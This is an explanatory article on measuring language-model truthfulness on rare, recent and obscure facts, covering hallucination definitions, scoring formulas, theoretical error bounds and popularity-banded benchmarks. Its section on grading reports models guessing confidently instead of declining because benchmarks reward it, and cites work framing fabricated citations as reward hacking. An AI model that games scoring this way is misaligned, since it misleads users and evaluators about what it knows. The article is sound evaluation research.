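# Testing whether language models stay truthful on unfamiliar facts

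## What is being measured

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can give the capital of France or the plot of *Hamlet* without looking anything up. It can also give a wrong birthday, in the same tone, for someone who hardly appears in the text it learned from. Research on whether truthfulness generalises examines how far good answers on well-covered facts carry over to rare, recent, specialised or foreign-language ones. Evaluators ask the same model both kinds of question and compare the results.

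### How facts get into a model

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Openly released models have from about a billion to several hundred billion of them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers don't enter facts directly. If the model can complete "Albert Einstein was born on", it is because training on many sentences containing the date made that completion more probable.

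In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with published training data. They added passages about invented things, such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars, so that the model could not have learned these facts from any other text. Each exposure raised the probability of the right completion almost at once, but much of the gain faded as the model trained on other text. When the model saw a passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, the small gains accumulated. Chang and colleagues think this explains why models do badly on long-tail facts, the many facts that few documents mention, because the gain from one mention can fade before the next one arrives. That seems plausible, but it is an extrapolation, since they followed the invented facts for only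 about 2,000 steps and a full pretraining run is far longer.

Whether a model can recall a fact depends on more than how often the fact is repeated in its training text. In the synthetic experiments that *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews, models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it in several different phrasings. Models also learn fewer facts when facts are removed from the training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on ordinary text with models trained on an anonymised version. On LAMA, a standard set of factual questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 34.7% when trained on the ordinary text and 3.9% when trained on the anonymised version.

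Closed-book answering means answering from the parameters alone, without search or supplied documents. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020). Most earlier question-answering systems had been given a passage containing the answer or had looked one up, but this paper gave the model only the question. Closed-book tests isolate what the parameters supply. When the prompt includes a document, an answer may come from the document or from the parameters, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that when the two conflict, models tend to favour the memorised answer more for frequently mentioned subjects, though this varies a good deal between models. Even a closed-book error has more than one possible cause, since the fact may be absent from the parameters or may be stored there but not recalled. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026)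 calls these cases "empty shelves" and "lost keys".

### What counts as a hallucination

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a dictionary definition of hallucination as a plausible but false or misleading response from an AI system. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) likewise write of "plausible falsehoods", and they note a common rival definition, which is output that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The two definitions often, but not always, cover the same answers.

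*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues for the rival definition, in which "hallucination" means inconsistency with what the model had access to, and "factuality" means correctness against the world. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data. For example, a user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, which does not exist, and the model describes its unique collections of novels. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input. If a document in the prompt says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true.

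The reverse case is the contentious one. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and in December 2024 a user asks where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The model answers Tokyo. This is false, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues count it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. *Memory vs. Context?* uses a more recent example from football. Argentina were the men's world champions from 2022 until the 2026 final, and a model trained between those dates will still name them as champions afterwards.

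Bang and colleagues separate consistency with the training data from truth about the world, and there are decent reasons to do so. The training data are a fixed body of text, while the truth about the world can be hard to establish. The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when unsure prevents invention without adding knowledge, whereas up-to-date documents add knowledge but may not make the model less likely to invent answers.

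Evaluators can seldom inspect the training data, so HalluLens has to assume that advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, and it grades answers against Wikipedia pages. A direct check requires a model with open training data, such as the small nanochat models in *NanoKnow* (2026), which were consistently more accurate on questions whose answers the pretraining text supported. Training data also contain many falsehoods, which is probably the worse problem for anyone interested in truthfulness. HalluLens does not count an answer as a hallucination if anything in the training data supports it, even if the model is repeating a conspiracy theory from a web forum.

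*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its 817 questions invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A model fails these questions because it has learned a common human error, which is different from inventing an answer about something it learned little or nothing about.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) attribute the dispute over what counts as hallucination to unstated assumptions. They argue that every definition assumes a reference world that fixes what is true, a view of that world available to the model, and a policy for cases where sources conflict. An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. Suppose a passage in the prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model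 replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, and a researcher working on general question answering might not. Neither is mistaken, because they are using different reference worlds.

For testing unfamiliar facts, the actual world is a more useful reference than the training data, because a false answer misleads anyone who relies on it, whatever the training data contained. From here on, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact when it could have declined to answer. Out-of-date answers and pure inventions both count as false, so an evaluator who wants to distinguish them has to separate facts that changed after the training cut-off (the date after which little or no text entered the training data) from facts that did not. The choice of reference matters less for stable facts. Bang and colleagues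 found that their own short-answer test ranked models in much the same order as SimpleQA, a set of short questions designed to test factuality.

### Familiar and unfamiliar facts

A knowledge distribution is the mix of facts that a set of questions draws on, described by how common, recent, specialised or local the facts are. Evaluators shift the distribution when they change this mix but keep the form of the questions and the grading the same. The familiar split contains questions about facts that training text covers well, and the shifted split contains questions about facts that it covers less or not at all.

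Two questions about birthdays can have the same wording and type of answer, and differ only in how often the fact occurs in a model's training text. Large models seldom get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong, because the date appears often in that text. Kalai and colleagues asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist and the first author of their paper, and told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, if its answers are read as day and month. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. This difference in how often a fact occurs is narrower than what machine learning usually calls distribution shift, which also covers prompts with an unusual form, such as a trick question about whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead.

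Birthdays also follow no pattern that would let a model work out a missing one. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained can be expected to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The number of facts seen once is used to estimate how many others the model has not seen at all. The bound depends on the model's probabilities being reasonably well calibrated, as they typically are after pretraining. Later training can bring errors below the bound by teaching the model to say "I don't know".

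Familiarity comes in degrees. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications down to topics with fewer than 50, and checked the references automatically against bibliographic databases. For 16 of the models, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the curve

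$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the Greek letters inside the brackets are constants fitted to the data. The two variables explained about 60% of the variation in quality. $S$ is only a stand-in for how often a topic occurs in training text, which nobody counted directly. Still, the curve has no point at which a fact turns from familiar into unfamiliar, so wherever evaluators divide their two splits, they are cutting a slope.

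### Three claims and three formulas

The claim that truthfulness generalises may mean that accuracy holds up, so that the model gets obscure people's birthdays right as often as famous people's. This would be surprising for closed-book answers, given how facts enter the parameters. A weaker claim is that the share of answers that are false is no higher for obscure people than for famous ones. Generalising could also mean that the model still declines to answer when it does not know, which is possible even if it loses most of its accuracy on the shifted split.

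To tell these apart, a grader has to sort responses into more than right and wrong. Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $i$ incorrect, $p$ partly correct (accurate but not detailed enough) and $a$ abstentions. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+i+p+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{i+p+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+i+p+a}$$

with the hallucination rate and the net score as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define them. The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers. It gives the fraction of cases in which the model, having failed to produce the right answer, asserted a wrong one.

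Suppose a model is asked 100 questions from the familiar split. It answers 60 correctly, 20 incorrectly and 5 partly correctly, and declines 15. Its accuracy is 60%. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of the 40 responses that were not fully correct, or 50%, and its net score is 60 − 20 = 40. The table compares this result with two invented outcomes on a shifted split.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
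|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar split | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 60% | 50% | 40 |
| Shifted split, cautious model | 20 | 20 | 5 | 55 | 20% | 25% | 0 |
| Shifted split, guessing model | 20 | 70 | 5 | 5 | 20% | 87.5% | −50 |

Accuracy is the same in the two lower rows, although the guessing model gives false answers three and a half times as often. A steady hallucination rate can also mislead. If accuracy fell from 60% to 20% and the rate stayed at 50%, the model would make 40 false statements per hundred questions instead of 20. It would still assert something false half the time when it lacked the answer, but it would lack the answer twice as often.

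The net score adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an error, while declining scores 0. An attempt with probability $q$ of being right is worth $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$ points on average, so answering is better than declining only when $q$ is above one half. Under plain accuracy, errors lose no points, so guessing is always at least as good as declining. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0 and a net score of 0, and only its accuracy, which is also 0, shows that it is useless.

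Published hallucination rates do not all use the same denominator. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted answers, which in the familiar-split example gives 20 out of 85, or about 24% instead of 50%. On their 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia, GPT-4o answered 53% correctly and declined 4%, while Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, answered 32% correctly and declined 57%. Wrong answers made up 45% of GPT-4o's attempts and 27% of Llama's. As a share of all responses that were not correct, they made up roughly 91% and 17%. The net scores are about 9 for GPT-4o and 20 for Llama, which puts Llama ahead. It is unclear whether Llama deserves credit for its caution, because Bang and colleagues assume the answers were in its training data and so count each abstention as a false refusal.

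## Why tests on familiar facts overstate reliability

A factual benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and its overall score is an average over different kinds of fact. The average depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark includes, and that mix may be quite different from what users ask.

### The mix of questions

Let $w_k$ be the share of questions that concern facts of kind $k$, and $a_k$ the model's accuracy on them. Overall accuracy is then

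$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

A hypothetical model answers 90% of questions about common facts correctly and 40% of questions about rare ones. On a benchmark where 80% of the questions concern common facts, it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%. If only 40% of its users' questions concern common facts, it answers 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60% of them correctly overall. The 20-point drop is the change in the share of common facts (40 points) multiplied by the gap in accuracy (50 points).

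The mix of common and rare facts can also change which of two models looks better. A second invented model, which scores 84% on common facts and 55% on rare ones, gets 78.2% on the benchmark and 66.6% in use. Its score is lower than the first model's on the benchmark but higher in use.

Hallucination rates leave out correct answers, so each kind of fact counts in proportion to its share of the model's failures rather than its share of the questions. Rare facts make up 20% of the benchmark above but 12 of the first model's 20 failures per hundred questions. In use, they make up 36 of its 40 failures per hundred. If the model asserts something false in 50% of its failures on common facts and 80% of its failures on rare ones, its hallucination rate rises only from 68% on the benchmark to 77% in use, while its false statements per hundred questions rise from about 14 to 31.

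*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as heavily skewed, in that a small fraction of facts appear very often and most appear rarely. It reports that larger models and more data mainly improve performance on the frequent facts. One of its examples is law, where models can do well on bar exam questions and still invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. Practising lawyers' questions presumably concern these local rules more often than bar exam questions do.

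Few people outside an AI company know what its users ask, so the weights for ordinary use are usually guesses. Without the true weights, we can conclude only that the first invented model's accuracy in use is between 40% and 90%. Even this assumes that users' questions about rare facts are no harder than the benchmark's.

### Overlap between test and training questions

A question is familiar in a narrower sense when the model trained on the question itself. Around 2020, developers typically trained a question-answering system on one batch of questions with answers and tested it on another batch from the same collection. Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how much the two batches overlapped in three popular collections.

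A test question had an answer overlap if it shared at least one accepted answer with a training question, which a program can check. It had a question overlap if a training question paraphrased it and had the same answer. Automatic matching gave too many false hits and misses for question overlap, so three expert annotators read through similar questions by hand. The table gives the percentages as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces them, with the average number of accepted answers per question.

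| Collection | Answer overlap | Question overlap | Accepted answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.6% | 32.5% | 1.2 |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% | 13.7 |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% | 2.4 |

Answer overlap, where a test answer also appears in the training data, is weak evidence of a problem. Two unrelated questions can both have the answer "1945", and a collection that accepts nearly 14 answers per question will produce more matches by chance. Question overlap, where a test question paraphrases a training question, is more serious. In Natural Questions, each overlapping test question had an average of 2.8 duplicates in the training data. A system that could only recognise paraphrases and repeat the stored answers could score up to 32.5%.

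The textbook concludes that models solved these tests by memorising instead of generalising. The percentages in the table aren't enough to establish that, because a system that was good at new questions would get the duplicates right too. Accuracy has to be measured separately on duplicates and new questions. If a hypothetical system got 70% of the duplicates in Natural Questions right and 20% of the other questions, its overall score would be about 36%, nearly double its accuracy on new questions. This overall score is the same weighted sum as before, with duplicates as one of the kinds.

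Linqing Liu and colleagues (2021) divided test questions into three sets: those that overlapped with the training questions, those that recombined elements the training questions contained separately, and those that mentioned new entities, such as people or places. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed *Jaws*?" and "When did *E.T.* come out?" Then "When did *Jaws* come out?" is a recombination, and a question about any other film has a new entity. A system might handle new combinations but fail on new names, or the reverse, and a single "no overlap" group would hide the difference.

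Both studies relied on having the complete list of training questions. Current language models train on a large part of the web, and their developers seldom publish the text, so outsiders can't list the overlaps. The kind of overlap that matters has also changed. A model can answer closed-book only if its training text contained the fact or something from which it could infer the fact, so the test isn't flawed just because the fact appears there. The concern is now that the training text may contain the test's own question next to its answer.

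A model can easily have trained on the questions in a public benchmark. SimpleQA's questions and answers are on two public websites. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also has a private set for detecting models that have trained on the public one. Public copies also change what a benchmark measures over time. Chang and colleagues found that each exposure to a fact makes the right completion a little more probable, so an obscure fact becomes less obscure when it is used as a test question and websites copy it. It is hard to know how large this effect is for a given model without comparing its scores on public and private questions.

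### Facts that occur once in the training text

Even if a test had no leaked questions, there would be a statistical reason to expect more false answers on rare facts than on common ones, at least from a base model (one that has only been pretrained). Kalai and Vempala first set out the argument behind the 20% bound for birthdays in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

It starts with an estimator that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. Imagine 1,000 training sentences, each giving one person's birthday, and suppose 200 of them are about people who appear in no other sentence. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next such sentence concerns somebody new is

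$$\frac{\text{facts that occur exactly once}}{\text{training examples}} = \frac{200}{1000} = 20\%$$

This works because if we hide one of the 1,000 sentences at random, the chance that none of the other 999 contains its fact is exactly 200 in 1,000. The denominator is the number of sentences, not people, so 100 sentences about Einstein's birthday add 100 to it.

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often things occur. If 20% of new birthday sentences would state facts missing from the training text, a calibrated model has to put about 20% of its probability on birthdays absent from it. The training text doesn't show which of 365 dates is right for these people, so nearly all of that probability falls on wrong dates, and roughly a fifth of the birthday sentences the model generates will be false. A model that stated only birthdays from its training text would avoid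 these errors, but it would be miscalibrated by about 20%.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". In their version, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact occurs once, $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With $s$ = 20% and 100 million examples, the second term subtracts about half a point and the third about 1.5 points, which leaves a floor of 18% minus the miscalibration. With a million examples the floor falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 the result is negative, so the formula sets no floor. The 2023 paper's simplest bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements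 to false ones. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 82 points, which is more than the 20% in this example, so that bound would set no floor here either.

Kalai and colleagues derive their version of the floor from a more general result, which the 2023 paper did not have. Any language model can serve as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on a test made up of half true statements and half random false ones. On birthdays absent from the training text, the classifier can do little better than chance, so its error rate is close to one half and the model's generation error rate is close to 100%.

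The proofs assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, that its examples are independent draws from a world that does not change, and that the facts are arbitrary, as birthdays are. The 2023 version also assumes one fact per document, many more possible falsehoods than facts, and no unseen fact that is much more likely than the others. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, so Kalai and colleagues reasonably expect real error rates to be higher. But the bound depends on the facts being arbitrary, and a model that can guess someone's nationality from their name will have an error rate below it.

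*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes the conclusion that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the conclusion that it hallucinates at a rate close to the probability of meeting an unseen fact. The second conclusion requires stronger assumptions. If we assume only that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and nothing about how often the true ones occur, the error term grows with the size of the training text until the bound on the hallucination rate becomes uninformative.

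Each kind of fact has its own floor on the error rate. Country capitals appear over and over in training text, so their floor is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. A benchmark of capitals can't be used to estimate the floor for birthdays that appeared only once, in an obituary. The theorem behind the birthday floor also assumes that questions come up with the same frequencies as in the training text, so Einstein counts for a lot in the average. If users ask mostly about people whom the text mentions once or never, the model will do worse than the floor suggests.

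Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship the theory predicts between one-off facts, miscalibration and hallucination. They had hoped to treat the bound as an equation and estimate its coefficients, but the coefficients varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they kept to the direction of the effects. They also point out that miscalibration depends on the true distribution of facts, which usually can't be observed outside an artificial setting. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, say that this work largely corroborates the theory. That seems fair for the direction of the effects, but the results don't support using 20% as a forecast for an actual model.

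Invented scholarly references are among the best-known hallucinations, yet few references should occur only once, because authors list their publications on websites and CVs, and indexes copy them. Some other cause is therefore producing most of these errors, which is consistent with a lower bound. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Smith and colleagues found that model size explained a good part of the quality of references, but the formula has no term for size.

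The bound is also a result about base models, which hardly anybody uses. Pretraining encourages calibration because if scaling some of a model's probabilities up or down would lower its training loss, training would normally have made that change already. Later training has other goals. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that uses a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

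### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues make a separate claim about why models still invent answers if later training can teach them to decline. This claim does not depend on the statistics of rare facts. Most benchmarks mark each response right or wrong and give an abstention the same zero as an error. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

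Nine of the ten benchmarks examined from widely followed leaderboards gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance might earn less than a fair answer containing factual errors.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. O4-mini was more accurate, but its hallucination rate was about 97%, compared with 25% for GPT-5-mini, and its net score was −56, compared with −5. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that errors carried no penalty and asked for their best guess. With those instructions, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. So o4-mini had led because it was more willing to guess, not because it knew more.

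The same paper tests a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which a model answers a question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the net score from 43 to 52. Accuracy also fell and the net score rose for the other three models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. The paper's remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question, for example that declining earns 75% of the credit, so that a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

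Tests on familiar facts make a model's habit of guessing hard to see. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses the rest makes at most 10 false statements per hundred questions. If it knows only 20%, guessing can produce up to 80.

The experiments show that accuracy ranks a guesser above a more careful model, but not how much of the guessing in current models results from such rankings. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and an incentive to guess as causes, but that their analysis of training does not separate the two empirically. The later paper proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally poor at producing the fact in both cases, but the honest response differs. The paper presents its proposal as a complement to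 the earlier argument, not a correction.

Liu and colleagues agree that declining when unsure helps, but they object that the task still fails because the model's knowledge of the world is incomplete. A user who needed the birthday still doesn't have it. This is true, but the objection is about usefulness, and a person who gets no answer is normally better off than one who gets a false one. Kalai and colleagues concede a different limit, that real users rarely state how sure they want the model to be. A test that includes its scoring rule is therefore less like ordinary use.

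### Tests made of questions that models miss

Some benchmarks understate reliability instead. When Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built SimpleQA in 2024, they favoured questions that GPT-4, then a leading model, failed to answer correctly. One of the 4,326 questions is about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna, the Mexican general, was vice president. Jackson and colleagues also filtered AA-Omniscience for difficulty. Choosing hard questions keeps a benchmark useful for longer, since one on which every model scores 98% can't distinguish between them, but it also lowers the scores.

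In another invented case, users ask 1,000 questions, and models A and B each answer 800 correctly. An evaluator builds a hard benchmark from the 200 questions that A missed. If A gives the same answers again, it scores 0%. If B missed 100 of those 200, it scores 50%. Both models are right 80% of the time in ordinary use, but the benchmark makes both look much worse, and it makes A look worse than B only because the evaluator filtered against A.

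The distortion is probably smaller for models that differ more from the one used to filter the questions. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA in February 2026, asking each question as written, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got 49% each, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 37%. Claude Opus 4.5's score does not mean that it was wrong or had no answer on 63% of the questions its users asked. Gemini's score may not be due entirely to broad knowledge, since the questions had been public for a long time by then.

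Reweighting can't undo this kind of selection, because it only adjusts the share of each kind of question and assumes that accuracy within each kind stays the same. A difficulty filter lowers accuracy within every kind. To recover B's 80%, the evaluator would need the 800 questions that the filter removed, of which B got 700 (87.5%) right. The calculation would then be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 87.5% = 80%. But benchmark makers seldom publish the questions they discard. A score on SimpleQA's hard questions, or on common facts, is thus good evidence about questions chosen in the same way, but it doesn't give a model's accuracy on any other mix.

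## Splitting questions by how common a fact is

If an evaluator reports accuracy separately for common and rare facts, readers can apply their own weights instead of relying on the benchmark's mix. To do this, the evaluator has to put a number on how common each fact is. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of exposure, meaning how often the model is likely to have met the fact in training.
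2. Score every candidate fact with that measure.
3. Cut the range of scores into bands, from common to rare.
4. Write the questions for all bands from the same templates, so that only the facts differ.
5. Check that the measure tracks exposure, for example by reading some of the documents it counted.

### Measures of exposure

Most of these tests take their facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Wikidata and DBpedia are two large public knowledge graphs. Some measures of how common a fact is score only the subject of the triple, here Dante, and others score the whole fact.

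| Measure | What it counts | Usable when the training text is secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to the subject's Wikipedia page | Yes |
| Mentions | Documents or links that name the subject | Yes for Wikipedia links, otherwise only with a public corpus as a stand-in |
| Joint mentions | Documents that name both the subject and the answer | Only with a public corpus as a stand-in |
| Position in a knowledge graph | Facts or links attached to the subject | Yes |
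| Predictability | Probability that some language model gives to the name or statement | Yes |

Counting the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer comes closest to measuring how often a model was trained on the fact itself. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used this method. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the documents that name both Dante and Florence. Their software took about three weeks on a 128-core machine to match names to database entries in 2.1 terabytes of text. When they read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

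They also counted documents that named only the subject or only the answer. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but neither did among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. This makes sense because some facts about famous people are obscure. Scoring facts by the subject's page views, for example, would rate Einstein's birthday and his dentist's name as equally common.

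In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how common a fact is. Page views are free to look up, and the developers of GPT-3, the largest model in the study, had not released its training text. The other option for such models is to count mentions in a public corpus. Kandpal and colleagues compared joint mentions across five public corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, which means the corpora put facts in a similar order. This supports using a public corpus to rank facts for a model whose training text is unreleased, as long as that text resembles the public corpora, but not to estimate how many times the model saw a particular fact.

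Evaluators can also measure how common a fact is without a corpus, by using a model to estimate how predictable the statement is. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) defines rare statements as those to which a pretrained model assigns a low probability compared with others of similar length and format. On its test set, GPT-4's ability to identify incorrect statements was 21% lower for rare statements than for common ones. However, an unusual spelling can make even a famous name improbable. If evaluators score the facts with the model they are testing, the measure also isn't independent of the result.

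### Bands and templates

Kandpal and colleagues used tenfold bands (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and left bands with fewer than 500 questions out of their plots. In *RPDR*, a paper on searching for rare facts, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) called a question long-tail if its subject had a frequency between 10 and 100, infrequent up to 10,000, and frequent above that. Fixed cut-offs are easy to reproduce, but a frequency of 100 means something different for page views than for links.

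Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, sorted entities by popularity and split them into three bands, head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. For films, they measured popularity by votes on IMDb, a film database. The 767 most popular titles had received a third of all votes, the next 4,113 another third, and the remaining 7.5 million the rest. Where they had no votes or views, they counted the facts or publications attached to an entity, which tends to give a wider middle band. For three of their four domains, they also removed recent entities, since a new film has few votes whether or not it will become well known.

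Their test has 18,171 questions from 423 templates, and each template supplies the same number to every band. If votes reflect what people ask about, this equal split is a reasonable match for user interest. But they picked entities at random within each band, so a typical tail question is about a film that hardly anyone has voted on.

Bands can differ in difficulty for reasons other than popularity, even when they use the same templates. Mallen and colleagues found that models could guess the answers for some relations, such as nationality. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and showed no trend with popularity, so a band of rare facts with many of these questions would look too easy. Some obscure things also share names with famous ones. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the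 same title, instead of Stuart Woods.

### Accuracy on rare facts

Kandpal and colleagues tested open models, whose training text is public, on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. BLOOM, the largest of them with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant training documents, and over 55% of those that had around 10,000. Human annotators who could read the supporting text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare questions are not harder in themselves.

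To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web pages. They then trained a second model after deleting every relevant document for 100 questions in each band, which removed about 30% of C4. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did about equally badly on questions that had few.

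The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training could lower accuracy on those questions too. A third model trained after deleting a random 30% of C4 would have been a better control. Still, they describe the overall loss from shorter training as slight, so the deleted documents are the likelier cause of the large drop. The experiment compares many documents with none, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model gains when the number of documents rises from 10 to 100.

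Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations, and tested ten models on it. GPT-3 got 35% right overall. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and GPT-3 got 19%.

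Mallen and colleagues concluded from these last figures that larger models mostly improve on popular facts, while Kandpal and colleagues concluded that size also helps a good deal with rare facts. Their results differ less than their conclusions. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of its size, but so slowly that matching human accuracy would take more than $10^{18}$ parameters if the trend continued. (The paper's introduction gives $10^{15}$ as an example.) At that rate, a gain of four percentage points from a much larger model is what one would expect. Neither parameter count is a forecast for models with different training data or methods.

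Both studies measured only accuracy, so they can't show whether the models made more false statements about rare facts or declined more often. Sun and colleagues told 16 models to answer "unsure" when they were not confident. ChatGPT graded the answers, and its grades agreed with human judgement on 98% of a sample of 840. The table gives the results for two models, counting partly correct answers as false. The last column uses the earlier definition of hallucination rate, whereas Sun and colleagues define it as the share of all questions answered falsely.

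| | Correct | False | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 39% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 30% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 20% |
| Llama 2 (70B), head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 36% |
| Llama 2 (70B), torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 38% |
| Llama 2 (70B), tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 41% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by half from head to tail, but it gave fewer false answers in the tail because it declined far more often. When it did answer, though, its error rate still rose from 37% in the head to 46% in the tail. Llama 2 declined about as often in every band, so false answers replaced most of the correct answers it lost.

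The names of the bands can be misleading about how wide they are. On questions about films, GPT-4's accuracy was 59% in the head, 55% in the torso and 11% in the tail. Accuracy in the torso is close to that in the head because torso films are still among the most popular 0.1%. On questions about books, GPT-4 did slightly better in the torso than in the head.

The prompt also affects the results. When Sun and colleagues replaced the answerable example in the prompt with one from the same template as the test question, ChatGPT's accuracy in the head band rose from 29% to 38%, and its false answers rose from 17% to 25%. Accuracy fell from head to tail under every prompt, but comparing bands means little if the prompts differ.

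### Entities that have no Wikipedia page

Page views can't be used to measure how well known something is if it has no Wikipedia page. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) extracted names from a collection of a million conversations between users and chatbots. A web search found no Wikipedia page for 52% of the 7,917 entities it kept. Those without one included a driving school, a beer and a podcast.

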